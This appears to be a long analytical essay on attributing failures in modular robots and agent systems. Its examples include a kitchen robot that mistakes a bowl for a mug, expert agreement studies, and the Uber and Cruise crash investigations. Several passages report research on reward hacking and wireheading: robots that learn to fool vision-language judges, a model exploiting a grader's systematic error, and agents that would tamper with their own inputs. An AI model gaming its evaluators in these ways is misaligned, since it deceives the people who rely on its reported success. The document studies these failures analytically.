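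1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64.

The robot will not always choose a false mug, because the real one may be nearer. If the real mug is equally likely to come anywhere in the order of distance, the chance that the robot brings the wrong object is

1 − (1 − 0.98⁵¹) / (51 × 0.02) ≈ 0.37.

The robot therefore fails in more than a third of its attempts, although both modules perform as their makers promised. If the engineer corrects the list in any failed run, the robot will bring the mug, so under the replacement test every failure is due to a wrong label. This describes each run accurately, but it doesn't show that the detector is defective. With only five other objects in view, the same detector would falsely detect a mug about 10% of the time, which its makers may have thought good enough.

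The detector's error rate would have to fall to about 0.1% to bring the chance of a false mug among 50 objects down to 5%. The engineers could instead have the planner fetch the object with the highest confidence score, if real mugs usually score higher than false ones. Both teams delivered what they promised, so the choice between these changes depends on cost. If anyone made a mistake, it was combining the modules without working out how many objects the robot would see.

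The calculation depends on the errors being independent, but those of the vision-language model in Lim and colleagues' experiments were systematic. If the detector mislabels only one type of white bowl, but does so every time, its average error rate could still be 2%. Robots would then fail often in kitchens with that bowl and never elsewhere. It would be reasonable to call the detector defective despite its average, because its makers could find the bowl and retrain the detector on it.

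### Credit that depends on the order of repair

A team can also get a misleading answer by measuring how much each correction improves the success rate. Take an invented robot with these results:

| | Planner as built | Planner corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Detector as built | 40% | 55% |
| Detector corrected | 60% | 90% |

Two teams that make the same two corrections to the same robot can blame different modules. A team that corrects the detector first gains 20 points, then another 30 from the planner, and would credit most of the improvement to the planner. If the other team starts with the planner, it gains 15 points, then another 35 from the detector, and would credit the detector. The order matters because the separate gains add up to 35 points but correcting both modules gains 50, so 15 points appear only when both are correct.

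Game theorists use the Shapley value to divide a joint gain among the contributors. It averages what each one adds over every possible order:

- detector: (20 + 35) / 2 = 27.5 points;
- planner: (15 + 30) / 2 = 22.5 points.

These shares add up to 50 and no longer depend on which team went first. The method gives each module half of the 15 extra points, which is a reasonable convention but doesn't show where those failures came from. With n modules, the exact calculation also requires measuring the success rate for all 2ⁿ combinations of corrected and uncorrected modules. The captioning program has eight combinations, and Nushi and colleagues reported five of them. Kästner and colleagues mention a self-driving system, Baidu's Apollo, that combines 18 learned models, which would make 262,144 combinations.

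Even with all the combinations, the success rates don't reveal how many failures had a single fault. Suppose the robot attempted 100 tasks and no correction ever spoiled a task that would have succeeded. Forty tasks succeeded from the start, ten failed whatever the team corrected, and corrections rescued the other 50. If c is the number of tasks that either correction alone would rescue, then 20 − c respond only to the detector's correction, 15 − c respond only to the planner's, and 15 + c need both. Any value of c from 0 to 15 fits the results:

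| What rescues the task | Tasks if c = 0 | Tasks if c = 15 |
|---|---|---|
| The detector's correction, but not the planner's | 20 | 5 |
| The planner's correction, but not the detector's | 15 | 0 |
| Either correction alone | 0 | 15 |
| Only both corrections together | 15 | 30 |

The replacement test identifies one module for 35 of the 50 tasks in the middle column, but for only five in the last column. Yet the four success rates are the same in both columns. The Shapley values are also the same, because the method splits the credit equally whether either correction would be enough or the task needs both.

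The captioning results have the same limitation. The three separate gains may nearly add up to the joint gain because most bad captions had one faulty module. Alternatively, the captions that any one of several corrections could fix may have happened to offset those that needed more than one correction. Telling which explanation is right requires results for each photograph under each combination of corrections.

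### A wrong bowl that either module could put right

If the engineer corrects only the detector's list, the kitchen robot brings the mug. The robot also brings the mug if the engineer leaves the list alone and replaces the planner's choice with the mug's position. A successful repair therefore doesn't identify the faulty module. CanTest would attribute the failure to the detector because the detector's error came first.

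Defenders of the modular view can reply, as Ng would, that the planner chose correctly from the list it had, and that the engineer who sends the arm to the real mug is using information the planner never received. But that reply depends on comparing each module with a standard, and the successful rerun adds only that the wrong label affected the outcome.

A permanent repair to the planner need not use such information. The engineers could have the robot ask the user to confirm its choice whenever the list includes both a mug and a bowl. The user would reject the bowl, and the robot would bring the other object, even with the old detector. Few people would conclude that the original error was a failure to ask.

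Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found the same thing in *DoVer*, which studied teams of language-model agents. In these teams, an orchestrator makes the plan and instructs specialized agents, such as one that browses the web. The researchers edited a plan or an instruction at a suspected point of failure and reran the task from there. Different edits could each repair the same failed task. They edited only the orchestrator's output, because improving a specialized agent usually meant rebuilding part of the system. A successful edit may therefore have compensated for a weak agent rather than corrected a fault in the orchestrator.

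In one of their logs, the orchestrator told the browsing agent to click a control that did not exist. The agent clicked an unrelated control instead of reporting the problem. Ma and colleagues think it would be wrong to attribute the failure to either one alone. An instruction to click a nonexistent control is much like a false label, but the browsing agent could see the page and could have noticed the problem, whereas the kitchen planner could not see the counter.

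Some methods allow more than one step to be responsible for a failure. *CausalFlow* (2026) counts a step as responsible if at least one replacement for it turns the failure into a success. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) describes the opposite problem, that changing one step at a time misses failures that several steps cause together. In the invented robot's results, such failures would account for between 15 and 30 of the 50 tasks that corrections rescued.

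### Rules for choosing one fault

Many teams still want to identify one fault for each failure, so they need a rule for choosing it. A common rule, which CanTest also follows, is to choose the earliest error whose correction would make the run succeed. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) applies this rule to teams of language-model agents. *HPFA* (2026) uses a similar rule for chains of reasoning and treats any later step that could also be repaired as a consequence of the first.

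The earliest step whose replacement could have prevented the error is not always a mistake. The mug's handle faced the wall, and if the robot had first driven to the other end of the counter, the detector might have labelled both objects correctly. A rule that accepts any successful replacement could then identify the robot's choice of where to stand as the fault, though nothing was wrong with that choice at the time. Zhang and colleagues' rule avoids this by considering only steps that someone has judged to be mistakes, but that judgment requires a standard for what counts as a mistake.

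Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look instead for the point at which failure becomes inevitable. If one agent invents a fact and a later fact-checking agent misses it, they attribute the failure to the checker. Suppose the kitchen robot's makers add a module that compares the object in the gripper with the request, and this module fails to reject the bowl. Under their rule, the fault moves from the detector to the new module, although the detector has not changed.

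Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, attribute an error to a step that had valid inputs but gave a wrong output, which is close to the reasoning about the tax program. They also assign no responsibility for an error that the system later corrects, so the same wrong label would count as a fault only in runs where the system doesn't correct it.

*NovaPlan* attributes each failure to the first stage whose output the next stage cannot reliably use. Under this rule, a later stage can hide an earlier one's errors. The robot's video generator counts as failing only if every video in a batch is unusable, because another stage filters out the bad ones. The generator's failure rate was 0.0% in the main trials, but on a harder assembly task, only 17 of 64 videos were physically feasible in one layout and 16 of 40 in another. A module with a low failure rate can still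 be important. No failures were attributed to the reasoning that guides recovery, but switching recovery off reduced success on long tasks from 76.7% to 50.0%.

Researchers can apply similar classes to a single model by dividing the text it writes into stages. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *EMBODIEDBENCH*, sorted the errors in 110 GPT-4o failures by whether they occurred when the model described the camera image, reflected on its earlier actions, reasoned about the task or wrote a plan. *ERA* (2025), which uses some of the same tasks, defines a perception error as an incorrect description of the current state. In household tasks with commands such as "find an apple", 55% of GPT-4o's errors were in planning, 41% in reasoning and 4% in perception. When the model controlled a robot arm directly, 44% were in planning and 33% in perception.

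A separate experiment by Yang and colleagues supports this pattern. On the household tasks, where few errors were perceptual, removing the images changed GPT-4o's success rate only from 56.3% to 58.0%. On the tasks with the arm, where many errors were perceptual, it fell from 28.9% to 16.2%. But the stages of one model's text are a weaker boundary than the kitchen robot's interface, because GPT-4o still has the image when it writes its plan. A wrong description may therefore not have caused a wrong choice.

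Wrong-object errors are especially hard to place in schemes that separate planning from execution. In *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) trained a model to recognize robot failures, using examples they made by altering successful runs. They class "wrong object manipulated" as a planning failure if the plan names the wrong object, and as an execution failure if the plan names the right object but the robot handles another. The kitchen robot's plan was to pick up the mug, but the arm picked up a bowl, so in this scheme the error is an execution failure, as a missed grasp would be.

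In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) use the same two headings, citing *Guardian*, but count any inappropriate target as a planning failure. Under their scheme, a robot that reaches for the basket when it should collect a cloth has made a planning error, and the kitchen robot's error would be classified the same way. They warn that a wrong classification can lead developers to improve the wrong component, which is a real risk when two related schemes classify the same grasp differently.

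*EgoUseBench* (2026) classifies the errors of agents that use websites while receiving first-person video. Choosing the wrong object is a perception error if the agent relied on a visual property that the video contradicts, an intent error if it settled on one referent when the request left the choice open, and a linking error if the item it selected on the page conflicts with the request. These classes are finer than a division into planning and execution, and closer to the distinction between perceptual and goal errors.

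The rules give these results for the mug and the bowl:

| Rule | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|
| Earliest mistake whose correction rescues the run | Detector |
| Earliest step with any replacement that rescues the run | Possibly the choice of where to stand |
| Point at which failure becomes inevitable | Detector, or a later checker if the robot has one |
| Valid input but wrong output | Detector |
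| First output that the next stage cannot use | No module |
| Planning or execution, with wrong targets under both | Execution |
| Planning or execution, with wrong targets under planning | Planning |

Three of the rules assign the error to the detector, at least for a robot without a checker, so the modular view's classification of this error is not arbitrary. The rules that give a different result either have no category for perception or identify something else, such as the earliest point at which someone could have prevented the failure.

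Other researchers don't require a single answer. *SpatialMem* (2026) lets one episode have several error tags. *CARE* (2026), which concerns customer-service agents, describes replaying a failure while changing the model, its written instructions or its tools one at a time. If the replays don't isolate a cause, the case keeps the label "multi-cause or unknown". The purpose is to avoid training the model to work around a broken tool, which would be like training the kitchen robot's planner to work around a bad detector.

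A fault can also lie in a mismatch between two modules. *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) sorts failures in two sets of grid puzzles into categories that can overlap. Incompatible judgements about the state of the task appeared in 85.0% of the failures, and actions that did not pursue the assigned sub-goal appeared in 31.1%. Only 8.4% came from poor planning or execution without either problem. A language model sorted the failures, so the exact shares depend on how it applied the categories. Still, a category for incompatible judgements suits cases like the tea robot's better than a choice between two modules does, because the robot's detector and planner used "cup" differently.

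### How far human experts agree

If failures usually had one identifiable fault, experts reading the same record should tend to find the same one. Most of the evidence comes from teams of language-model agents, where agreement among experts is moderate.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues had three experts identify the agent and step responsible for each of 184 failures. The experts marked between 15% and 30% of their own labels as uncertain, and settled them by discussion. Ma and colleagues later reviewed 29 of the cases and considered the agreed label uncertain in 14, some for more than one reason. In nine, the agents had tried several approaches, each with its own error. In five, the failure came from poor coordination between agents. In seven, the reviewers found no clear error at the step the experts had chosen.

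For *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, experts labelled 220 failures independently before discussing the uncertain ones. Their agreement was 0.72 for the responsible component and 0.64 for the step, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In Wang, Li and colleagues' study of household robots, agreement was 0.86 on a similar scale, but reviewers only had to choose among three broad categories.

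*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports the lowest agreement. Three experts read 289 records and marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure. Of the steps that anyone marked, all three experts marked 16.2%, exactly two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. These figures imply that when one expert marked a step, each of the other two had about a 48% chance of having marked it too.

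These percentages leave out the steps that no expert marked, on which they all agreed, so they make agreement look worse than alpha would. The researchers also deliberately gave no guidance about what the agents should have done. In one example, two analysts disagreed about whether a step was a mistake because one expected the agents to search the web first and the other thought they could start by writing code. They disagreed about the specification that Kästner and colleagues say is missing. People would probably agree more often about a kitchen robot's list, since they can compare "mug" with the object on the counter.

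Access to what passes between components helps identify the fault. Chen and colleagues' *Seeing the Whole Elephant* compares the answers of automated methods with the experts' final labels. Given only the components' outputs, one method identified the right component in 54% of failures and the right step in 17%. When it also had their inputs and a description of the system, the figures rose to 66% and 30%. When a similar method could rerun the system from suspected steps, as in a replacement test, its accuracy on steps rose to only 33%.

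## Whether the planner treats the label as evidence or as the target

A replacement test corrects the list before the planner chooses, so the planner never discovers that a label was wrong. People judge one another partly by how they respond to such a discovery, as with the cook who spits out the salted coffee. An engineer can look for a similar response in a robot by leaving the wrong label in place and giving the planner a way to discover the error.

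### Two planners that fetch the same bowl

Suppose two kitchen robots use the same detector but different planners. The evidence planner treats the label "mug" as a sign that the object is probably a mug. It assigns a value of 1 to delivering a mug and 0 to delivering anything else. The label planner assigns 1 to holding an object labelled "mug", whatever the object is. When the only choice is which object to fetch, both robots fetch the one labelled "mug", so both bring the white bowl if the detector mislabels it as a mug.

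Their choices differ when the robot can look again. Say that an object labelled "mug" really is a mug with probability 0.7. A close inspection costs 0.1 in time and always gives the right answer. There is also a mug in the next room that is certainly a mug, and it is worth 0.7 after the cost of the trip. If the evidence planner inspects the object first, it keeps the object when it is a mug and otherwise goes to the next room, so its expected value is

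0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.81.

| Choice | Evidence planner | Label planner |
|---|---|---|
| Take the object at once | 0.70 | 1 |
| Go straight to the next room | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Inspect the object first | 0.81 | at most 0.9 |

The planner that treats the label as evidence inspects the object. The planner that treats the label as the target takes the object without inspecting it, because an inspection can only take time or remove a label that the object already has.

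If the object is a mug with probability p, inspecting is worth 0.6 + 0.3p to the evidence planner, which is better than both alternatives when p is between 1/3 and 6/7 (about 0.86). At p = 0.7, the evidence planner would accept a penalty of up to 0.21 for inspecting, while the label planner would accept none at any probability.

The two planners also respond differently to a correction. If the user says "that's a bowl" as the gripper closes, the evidence planner lets go and heads for the next room, because it now assigns the bowl almost no value. The label planner keeps the bowl unless the remark changes the label. The planners also differ in how they value an offer to install a perfect detector before the robot chooses. The new detector raises the evidence planner's expected value from 0.70 to 0.91. If the label planner's goal condition refers to whichever detector is running, the new detector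 lowers its value from 1 to 0.91, and a detector that labelled everything "mug" would give it at least as high a value as the old one.

Bringing the bowl is therefore a perceptual error for the evidence planner and a goal error for the label planner.

### Goals defined on observations

Researchers studying idealized agents drew a similar distinction before anyone applied it to robots with detectors. Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) considered what an agent would do if it could rewrite its own inputs. Their delusion box sits between the world and the agent. It initially passes every observation through unchanged, but the agent can program it to output anything else.

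One of their agents seeks a goal that it judges from its observations alone. Its utility is 1 when the sequence of observations satisfies the goal, and each step of delay halves the value. Let k be the length of the shortest sequence of observations that would satisfy the goal, and let m be the number of steps needed to reach the goal honestly. Ring and Orseau argue, without a full proof, that the agent will use the box by the time its probability that the box exists exceeds

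2^(k − m).

If one observation is enough and reaching the goal without the box takes ten steps, the threshold is 2⁻⁹, or 1 in 512. They reach the same conclusion for an agent that maximizes reward and for one that tries to predict its inputs. Only an agent that seeks knowledge of its surroundings has a reason to leave the box alone most of the time.

"Holding an object labelled mug" is a goal of this kind, because the planner observes labels. The kitchen robot can't reprogram its detector, but it might get a plate labelled mug by sticking a photograph of a mug to it. A label planner that could predict how its actions change the labels would have a reason to do this whenever it was quicker than fetching a mug. Most planners can't make such predictions because they treat each label as a fixed property of an object. They would never discover the trick, so their failure to use it doesn't show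 that they value mugs.

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, write the two kinds of agent as two formulas. If the label takes the place of the reward in their version, the value of an action a is

V_label(a) = Σ B(s | a) · B("mug" | s)

for the label planner and

V_mug(a) = Σ B(s | a) · u(s)

for the evidence planner. Each sum runs over the possible states of the world s. B(s | a) is the probability the agent gives to s if it does a, and u(s) is 1 if the robot holds a mug in s and 0 otherwise. The detector appears in the first formula but not in the second. It still affects the evidence planner's choices, through the probabilities of the states.

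They also describe a way to tell a real second look from a fake one. Deciding to look in the fridge should not change how likely you think it is that there is milk inside, though seeing the milk should. In the kitchen, the evidence planner starts with a probability of 0.7 that the object is a mug. After the inspection, that probability will be 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 with probability 0.3, so its expected value is still 0.7. If the robot could expect the probability to rise on average, as it would by holding a picture of a mug in front of the camera, it would be producing evidence instead of gathering it. Everitt and Hutter use a related condition to restrict an agent that learns its goal from rewards, and prove that the restricted agent has no incentive to tamper with those rewards.

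Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed defining utility on the agent's model of the world. The agent first infers a model q from its history h of actions and observations. It then calculates

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z),

where z ranges over the ways the hidden parts of the world might have developed. Hibbard gives an everyday example. His dogs are out of sight, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges them to be reasonably happy. He cares about the dogs in his model, so he has a reason to avoid anything that would make the model wrong.

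In Hibbard's first worked example, the world has three hidden switches that change in a nearly regular cycle. The agent can observe two of them and earns 1 whenever it correctly guesses the position of the third. It can also overwrite its own observations, which serves as a delusion box, but Hibbard proves that it won't. Guessing blindly earns 0.5 on average, and the agent can do better only by tracking the cycle, which has a 1% chance of breaking at each step. Overwriting the observations would make its guesses worse. If the cycle never broke, an agent that had learned it would have no further reason to observe the switches.

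For the kitchen robot, a model-based goal assigns a value of 0.7 to taking the object at once, as the evidence planner does. But Hibbard notes that the designer must specify the goal before the agent has learned its model, and the specification must later be matched to something in that model. If the planner's model contains only a field called "label", then "mug" can match only that field, and the model-based agent is a label planner. The proposal helps only if the model represents what an object is separately from what the detector reported about it.

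A model-based goal also doesn't protect an agent whose model is wrong. Hibbard's short later note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), describes someone who doesn't want to be shot but mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and is shot trying to dry their hair.

### Search agents that stop at the wrong object

In almost every run, a robot searching a building for a named object faces the same choice as a planner that treats the label as evidence. The robot succeeds by stopping near the target, but stopping ends the run, so it can't correct a stop at the wrong object.

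Agents often stop at the wrong object. In *Decide Before You Move* (2026), about 70% of 600 simulated searches succeeded. In 72 of the failures, or about 40%, the agent stopped at an object it had mistaken for the target. In *HM3D-OVON*, Yokoyama, Ramrakhya and colleagues (2024) found that an end-to-end agent stopped at the wrong object in 17% to 21% of runs. That agent had no separate detector, so these errors don't depend on dividing the system into modules.

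The counts include some stops that were not errors. *Embodied Agents Take Control* (2026) describes an agent that stopped in front of a television but was marked as failing because nobody had annotated that television, and the nearest annotated one was 11.3 metres away. The corrected evaluation in *StopWatch* excludes runs with repeated evidence that annotators had missed a goal object or marked something else as one. A stop can also fail because of distance. In *Dual-Layer Semantic-Spatial Belief Mapping for Aerial Object Goal Navigation* (2026), only 42% of a drone's deliberate stops succeeded, partly because it sometimes recognized the target but stopped too far away.

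Stopping at the wrong object doesn't show which kind of planner the agent has. Many agents follow a rule such as "approach any object whose score for the target exceeds a threshold, then stop", and an engineer could have written that rule for either kind of planner.

### Agents that check again

Some newer agents do revise their opinion of a target on the way to it. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *ApexNav*, have the agent keep a running confidence for each object and each label it might deserve, including labels for things that resemble the target. A new detection with confidence c′ and visible size v changes the old confidence c, which rests on a total size n, to

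(n·c + v·c′) / (n + v).

If the object is in view and the detector doesn't report it, the new view's confidence, c′, is 0. Suppose one view gives a table a confidence of 0.8 for "bed", and two more views of the same size report no bed. The combined confidence falls to 0.4 and then to about 0.27. In one of the paper's examples, the agent sets off towards a table it has taken for a bed, then abandons it when later views don't confirm the bed, as a planner that treats the label as evidence should.

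Zhang and colleagues also tested versions of the agent that handled later views differently. On one benchmark, the full agent succeeded in 76.2% of runs. When each new detection overwrote the old confidence, success fell to 55.0%. When the agent kept the highest confidence it had recorded, so later views could not lower it, success was 67.9%. The full agent still stopped at the wrong object in more than 11% of runs on all three benchmarks, though missing annotations explain some of these cases.

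*CLOSER* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to adding the second look as a separate option. It starts with VLFM, a modular search agent, and changes only the stopping rule. In the full version, a vision-language model judges each candidate "yes", "no" or "uncertain". If the answer is "uncertain", the agent moves closer and collects more views until it can decide. In the table, a wrong rejection means the agent detected a real target and then rejected or abandoned it.

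| Stopping rule | Success | Stops at a wrong object | Wrong rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule | 63.6% | 19.4% | 13.8% |
| Yes or no, from GPT-4o-mini | 64.9% | 11.2% | 12.1% |
| Yes or no, from a smaller local model | 64.4% | 13.6% | 14.2% |
| "Uncertain" allowed, but no approach | 65.3% | 8.7% | 15.1% |
| "Uncertain" allowed, with approach | 66.1% | 6.4% | 9.3% |

Allowing the agent to be uncertain reduced wrong stops, but it also abandoned more real targets unless it could act on the uncertainty. When it could, it made the fewest errors of both kinds. It correctly settled 83.6% of the uncertain cases when it took a second look by approaching the object, compared with 32.4% when it only turned on the spot.

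Success rose by only 2.5 points, even though wrong stops fell by 13. Many of the runs that no longer ended at a wrong object instead ran out of time, ended in a collision or failed in some other way. Checking also left many systematic mistakes in place. The agent still accepted 35.4% of the sofas that the detector reported as beds, down from 79.2% with the detector alone.

Other results suggest that the benefit of checking depends on what else the system does. *ERA*, a 2026 navigation system unrelated to the household-task study of the same name, succeeds in 70.1% of runs with all its target checks and 67.6% without them. Most of that difference comes from updating the target's estimated position. Removing only the final checks before stopping lowers the success rate by 0.3 percentage points.

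Where the check takes place also affects what it shows about the planner. In *ReMemNav* (2026), a vision-language model that reports a target must confirm it from the selected view before the agent makes its final approach. In *Hierarchical Fast-Slow ReAct Agent for Zero-Shot Object-Goal Navigation* (2026), a similar gate rejects 16.7% of candidate detections before they reach the agent's map, so the module that chooses where to go never receives them. That module could be a label planner even though the system as a whole treats labels as evidence.

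A robot can also check after it has acted. Chen, Hadfield and colleagues (2026), in *VoLo*, built a robot arm with a vision-language model that checks the scene every five seconds. If the arm has picked up the wrong object, for example, the model can interrupt it and choose a correction. The full system completed 54.4% of a set of common-sense tasks, compared with 11.1% for the same action model alone. The vision-language model also did the planning, so checking accounts for only part of the difference.

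Some learning agents generate a picture or description of a future state and then try to reach it. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* argues that most such agents accept these targets without checking them, including ones they can never reach. It proposes using an estimator to reject unreachable targets. *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (2024) warns that a badly trained estimator can make the same mistakes as the planner, and that more training of the same kind won't necessarily correct them.

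An agent with such an estimator treats a proposed target as possibly wrong. But the estimator predicts whether the agent can reach the target, not whether the user asked for it. The white bowl would pass because the robot can reach it easily.

### Policies trained on a detector's verdict

A detector's mistakes can become part of what a system pursues if engineers use the detector's output as a reward in training. Many now do this with vision-language models, which classify footage of a robot by whether it has completed a task.

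Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, trained a simulated arm to fit a nut onto a peg, using rewards only from such a model. The model often signaled success too early, for instance while the arm was still picking up the nut. The arm collected more reward as training went on but never completed the task.

Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) report the same problem in *SOLE-R1*, with GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro as judges. Robots learned behaviour that looked successful to the judge but wasn't. The researchers also trained a model specifically to judge progress, and it was harder to exploit. Robots that learned from it alone succeeded on 24 of 40 new tasks, compared with fewer than 10 for robots that learned from the other judges. The mistakes can be ordinary, as in an example from *RoboReward* (2026) where a model built for robotics gave full marks to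 a run that ended with a toy monkey held above a towel instead of placed on it.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews experiments on language models trained with automatic graders, and concludes that a model can exploit a systematic mistake only if it can find what triggers it. When a grader wrongly rewarded the word "python", the share of problems solved at the first attempt fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When a false reward appeared only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it. A detector that always labels one type of white bowl "mug" is therefore a greater risk in training than one that makes the same number of mistakes at random.

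The kitchen robot stops bringing bowls as soon as it has a better detector, but a better judge wouldn't by itself correct these trained policies. The arm trained by Gumbsch and colleagues, for example, chooses its movements from camera images and doesn't use the judge after training. If engineers replaced the judge with a perfect one without further training, the arm would go on making the same useless movements. This is a fairly clear reason to call the arm's error a goal error, even though it began with a perceptual error by the judge.

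A false report of success can also do harm without any training. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) describes a planner that gives a robot one command at a time and uses a success detector to decide when to move on. The researchers corrupted the detector's answers. Errors in 10% of cases did no harm, but at higher rates false reports of success sharply reduced performance, probably because the planner moved on before the robot had finished. False reports of failure did less damage, but the errors were independent, so a later check could correct a false report of failure. The planner's mistakes were perceptual because it treated the false reports as evidence and had not learned to seek them.

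### When a failure to look again proves nothing

Offering the planner a second look is an imperfect test of whether it treats the label as evidence, because a planner that does will often have good reasons to skip it. The table varies one feature of the mug example at a time.

| Situation | Take the object at once | Inspect first | Does the evidence planner inspect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability 0.7, perfect inspection | 0.70 | 0.81 | Yes |
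| Inspection costs 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.66 | No |
| Inspection repeats the detector's mistake | 0.70 | 0.60 | No |
| Detector's score is 0.91, taken as a probability | 0.91 | 0.87 | No |
| Label has no score, taken as certain | 1 | 0.9 | No |
| Robot has no way to inspect | 0.70 | – | No |

The detector in the original kitchen gave the bowl a score of 0.91. An evidence planner that relied on the score would have fetched the bowl without checking it, just as a label planner would. The detector's overconfidence would be at fault. Wu and colleagues found that detectors often give lookalikes high confidence scores, and that raising the confidence threshold removes real targets before it removes these mistakes.

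When the label has no score, the evidence planner's values are 1 and 0.9, the same as the best values the label planner can get. Passing bare labels therefore removes the difference between the two planners, at least if the evidence planner takes every label as true. An engineer who sees such a robot ignore a second look can't infer anything about its goal from that.

The second look also has to be able to give a different answer. If the same detector mislabels white bowls from every angle, and the evidence planner knows this, another view is a waste of time. An imperfect inspection can still be worthwhile. If it gives the right answer with probability r whatever the object is, it is worth 0.42r + 0.39 in this example, which is better than acting at once if r is above about 0.74.

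A planner that looks again may still be a label planner. Suppose its goal condition is "holding an object that the final checker labels mug", and the final checker is always right. This planner gets 0.70 by taking the object at once and 0.81 by inspecting it first, just like the evidence planner. To tell the two apart, the engineer needs an option that changes the checker's answer without changing the object, such as the photograph of a mug. The photograph would not help the evidence planner reach its goal. In other systems, such as *ReMemNav*, the second look is a fixed rule. It shows that the designers doubted the detector, but not that the planner weighs the evidence.

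The test is informative when the interface and the set of actions have these features:

- The detector passes a probability for each kind of object, and the engineers have checked that objects with a score of 0.7 are what the label says about 70% of the time.
- Each object keeps its identity from one view to the next, so that a new label can revise an old one.
- The planner stores its estimate of what an object is separately from the detector's latest report.
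- The robot can gather more evidence at a known cost, from a source that doesn't share the detector's mistakes.
- The user can correct the robot, and the correction reaches the planner.

Probabilities need checking again when the robot moves to a new setting. Wu and colleagues trained a yes-or-no model to postpone its decision whenever its confidence was below a fixed threshold. In homes like those used to choose the threshold, it correctly postponed 81.4% of the cases where the view was too poor to decide, but on deliberately difficult images the rate fell to 46.8%. For their version with an explicit "uncertain" answer, the rate fell only from 84.6% to 79.2%.

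With such an interface, an engineer can vary the probability and the penalty for inspecting, rather than offer only a single look. In the mug example, an evidence planner should inspect objects with probabilities between 1/3 and 6/7, and at 0.7 it should stop inspecting once the penalty passes 0.21. A planner whose choices change near these values is weighing the label as evidence. If a planner has the scores and knows how to inspect but still takes the object at every probability and penalty, it is probably pursuing the label.

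The kitchen robot's planner looks up "mug" in the list, ignores the score and has no action for inspecting anything. If the engineer added an inspection action but left the goal condition as it is, the planner would never use it, because taking the object already makes "holding an object labelled mug" true. A planner whose target is the label would behave this way, but so would one that treats labels as evidence and takes every label as certain. Distinguishing the two would require two fields, and the code has only one, so nothing in the planner makes one description better than the other. If the engineer adds a second field and rewrites the goal condition to use it, the robot may start putting bowls back, but that behaviour will be evidence only about the new planner's goal.

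## How investigators assigned label errors in two driverless-car accidents

In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and then dragged her about 20 feet. In both cases the car planned its actions using wrong labels, and investigators had detailed logs. Neither car had an instruction that named a target, so neither made a referent error, and the accidents are relevant to the kitchen robot only by analogy. The closest counterpart to fetching the wrong object is a plan that would have suited a different object or event.

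### Uber in Tempe, March 2018

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents without assigning fault or blame. According to its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the Uber car's perception system labelled each object a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", which meant unknown. The software then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions (its tracking history) and a goal typical of objects with that label.

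The software generally assigned the goal of travelling along the lane to an object in a traffic lane labelled "vehicle" or "bicycle". It assigned no goal to an object labelled "other", which it treated as stationary and ignored unless the object was directly in the car's path. A pedestrian away from a crosswalk had no explicit goal either, though the software might predict a crossing from the person's movement if the label "pedestrian" persisted. Whenever a label changed, the software stopped using the object's tracking history.

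The radar first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph. The log then shows these labels and predictions:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | In the car's path? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | No |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | No |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | No |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left | No |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane | No |
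| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | No |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | No |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary | Partly |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane | Yes |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the object, but by 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible. Uber had designed the car to hold back braking for one second in an emergency, in case the alarm was false or the human operator took over. After that second, the car could no longer avoid the crash within its braking limits, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard only to soften a collision. The car sounded an alert and began to slow gradually, but hit the woman at 39 mph.

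The label did not fully determine the prediction. When the system newly labeled the object a "bicycle" 2.6 seconds before impact, it predicted that the object would stay still, but when it did so again at 1.2 seconds, it predicted movement along the car's lane. The NTSB notes that path prediction also used factors not shown in its timeline. The data came from Uber, and the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a supporting document, lists an Uber manager and a Volvo adviser in the group responsible for that part of the investigation.

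The investigators could date each wrong label to a tenth of a second, but they gave the probable cause of the crash as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. Their finding about the labels was that Uber had not adequately managed the risk that its system would misclassify a pedestrian and mispredict her path. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its training prepared operators for people crossing away from crosswalks.

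### Whether the label "pedestrian" would have been enough

The NTSB gives three reasons why the software could not predict the woman's path. The software never labelled her a pedestrian, it did not use her tracking history after changing her label, and it could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. The NTSB does not say whether labelling her correctly would alone have prevented the crash, but its description of the design is enough for a rough answer.

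Briefly labeling her correctly as a pedestrian would probably not have helped. The software discarded an object's tracking history whenever its label changed, and it did not assign pedestrians a goal of crossing there.
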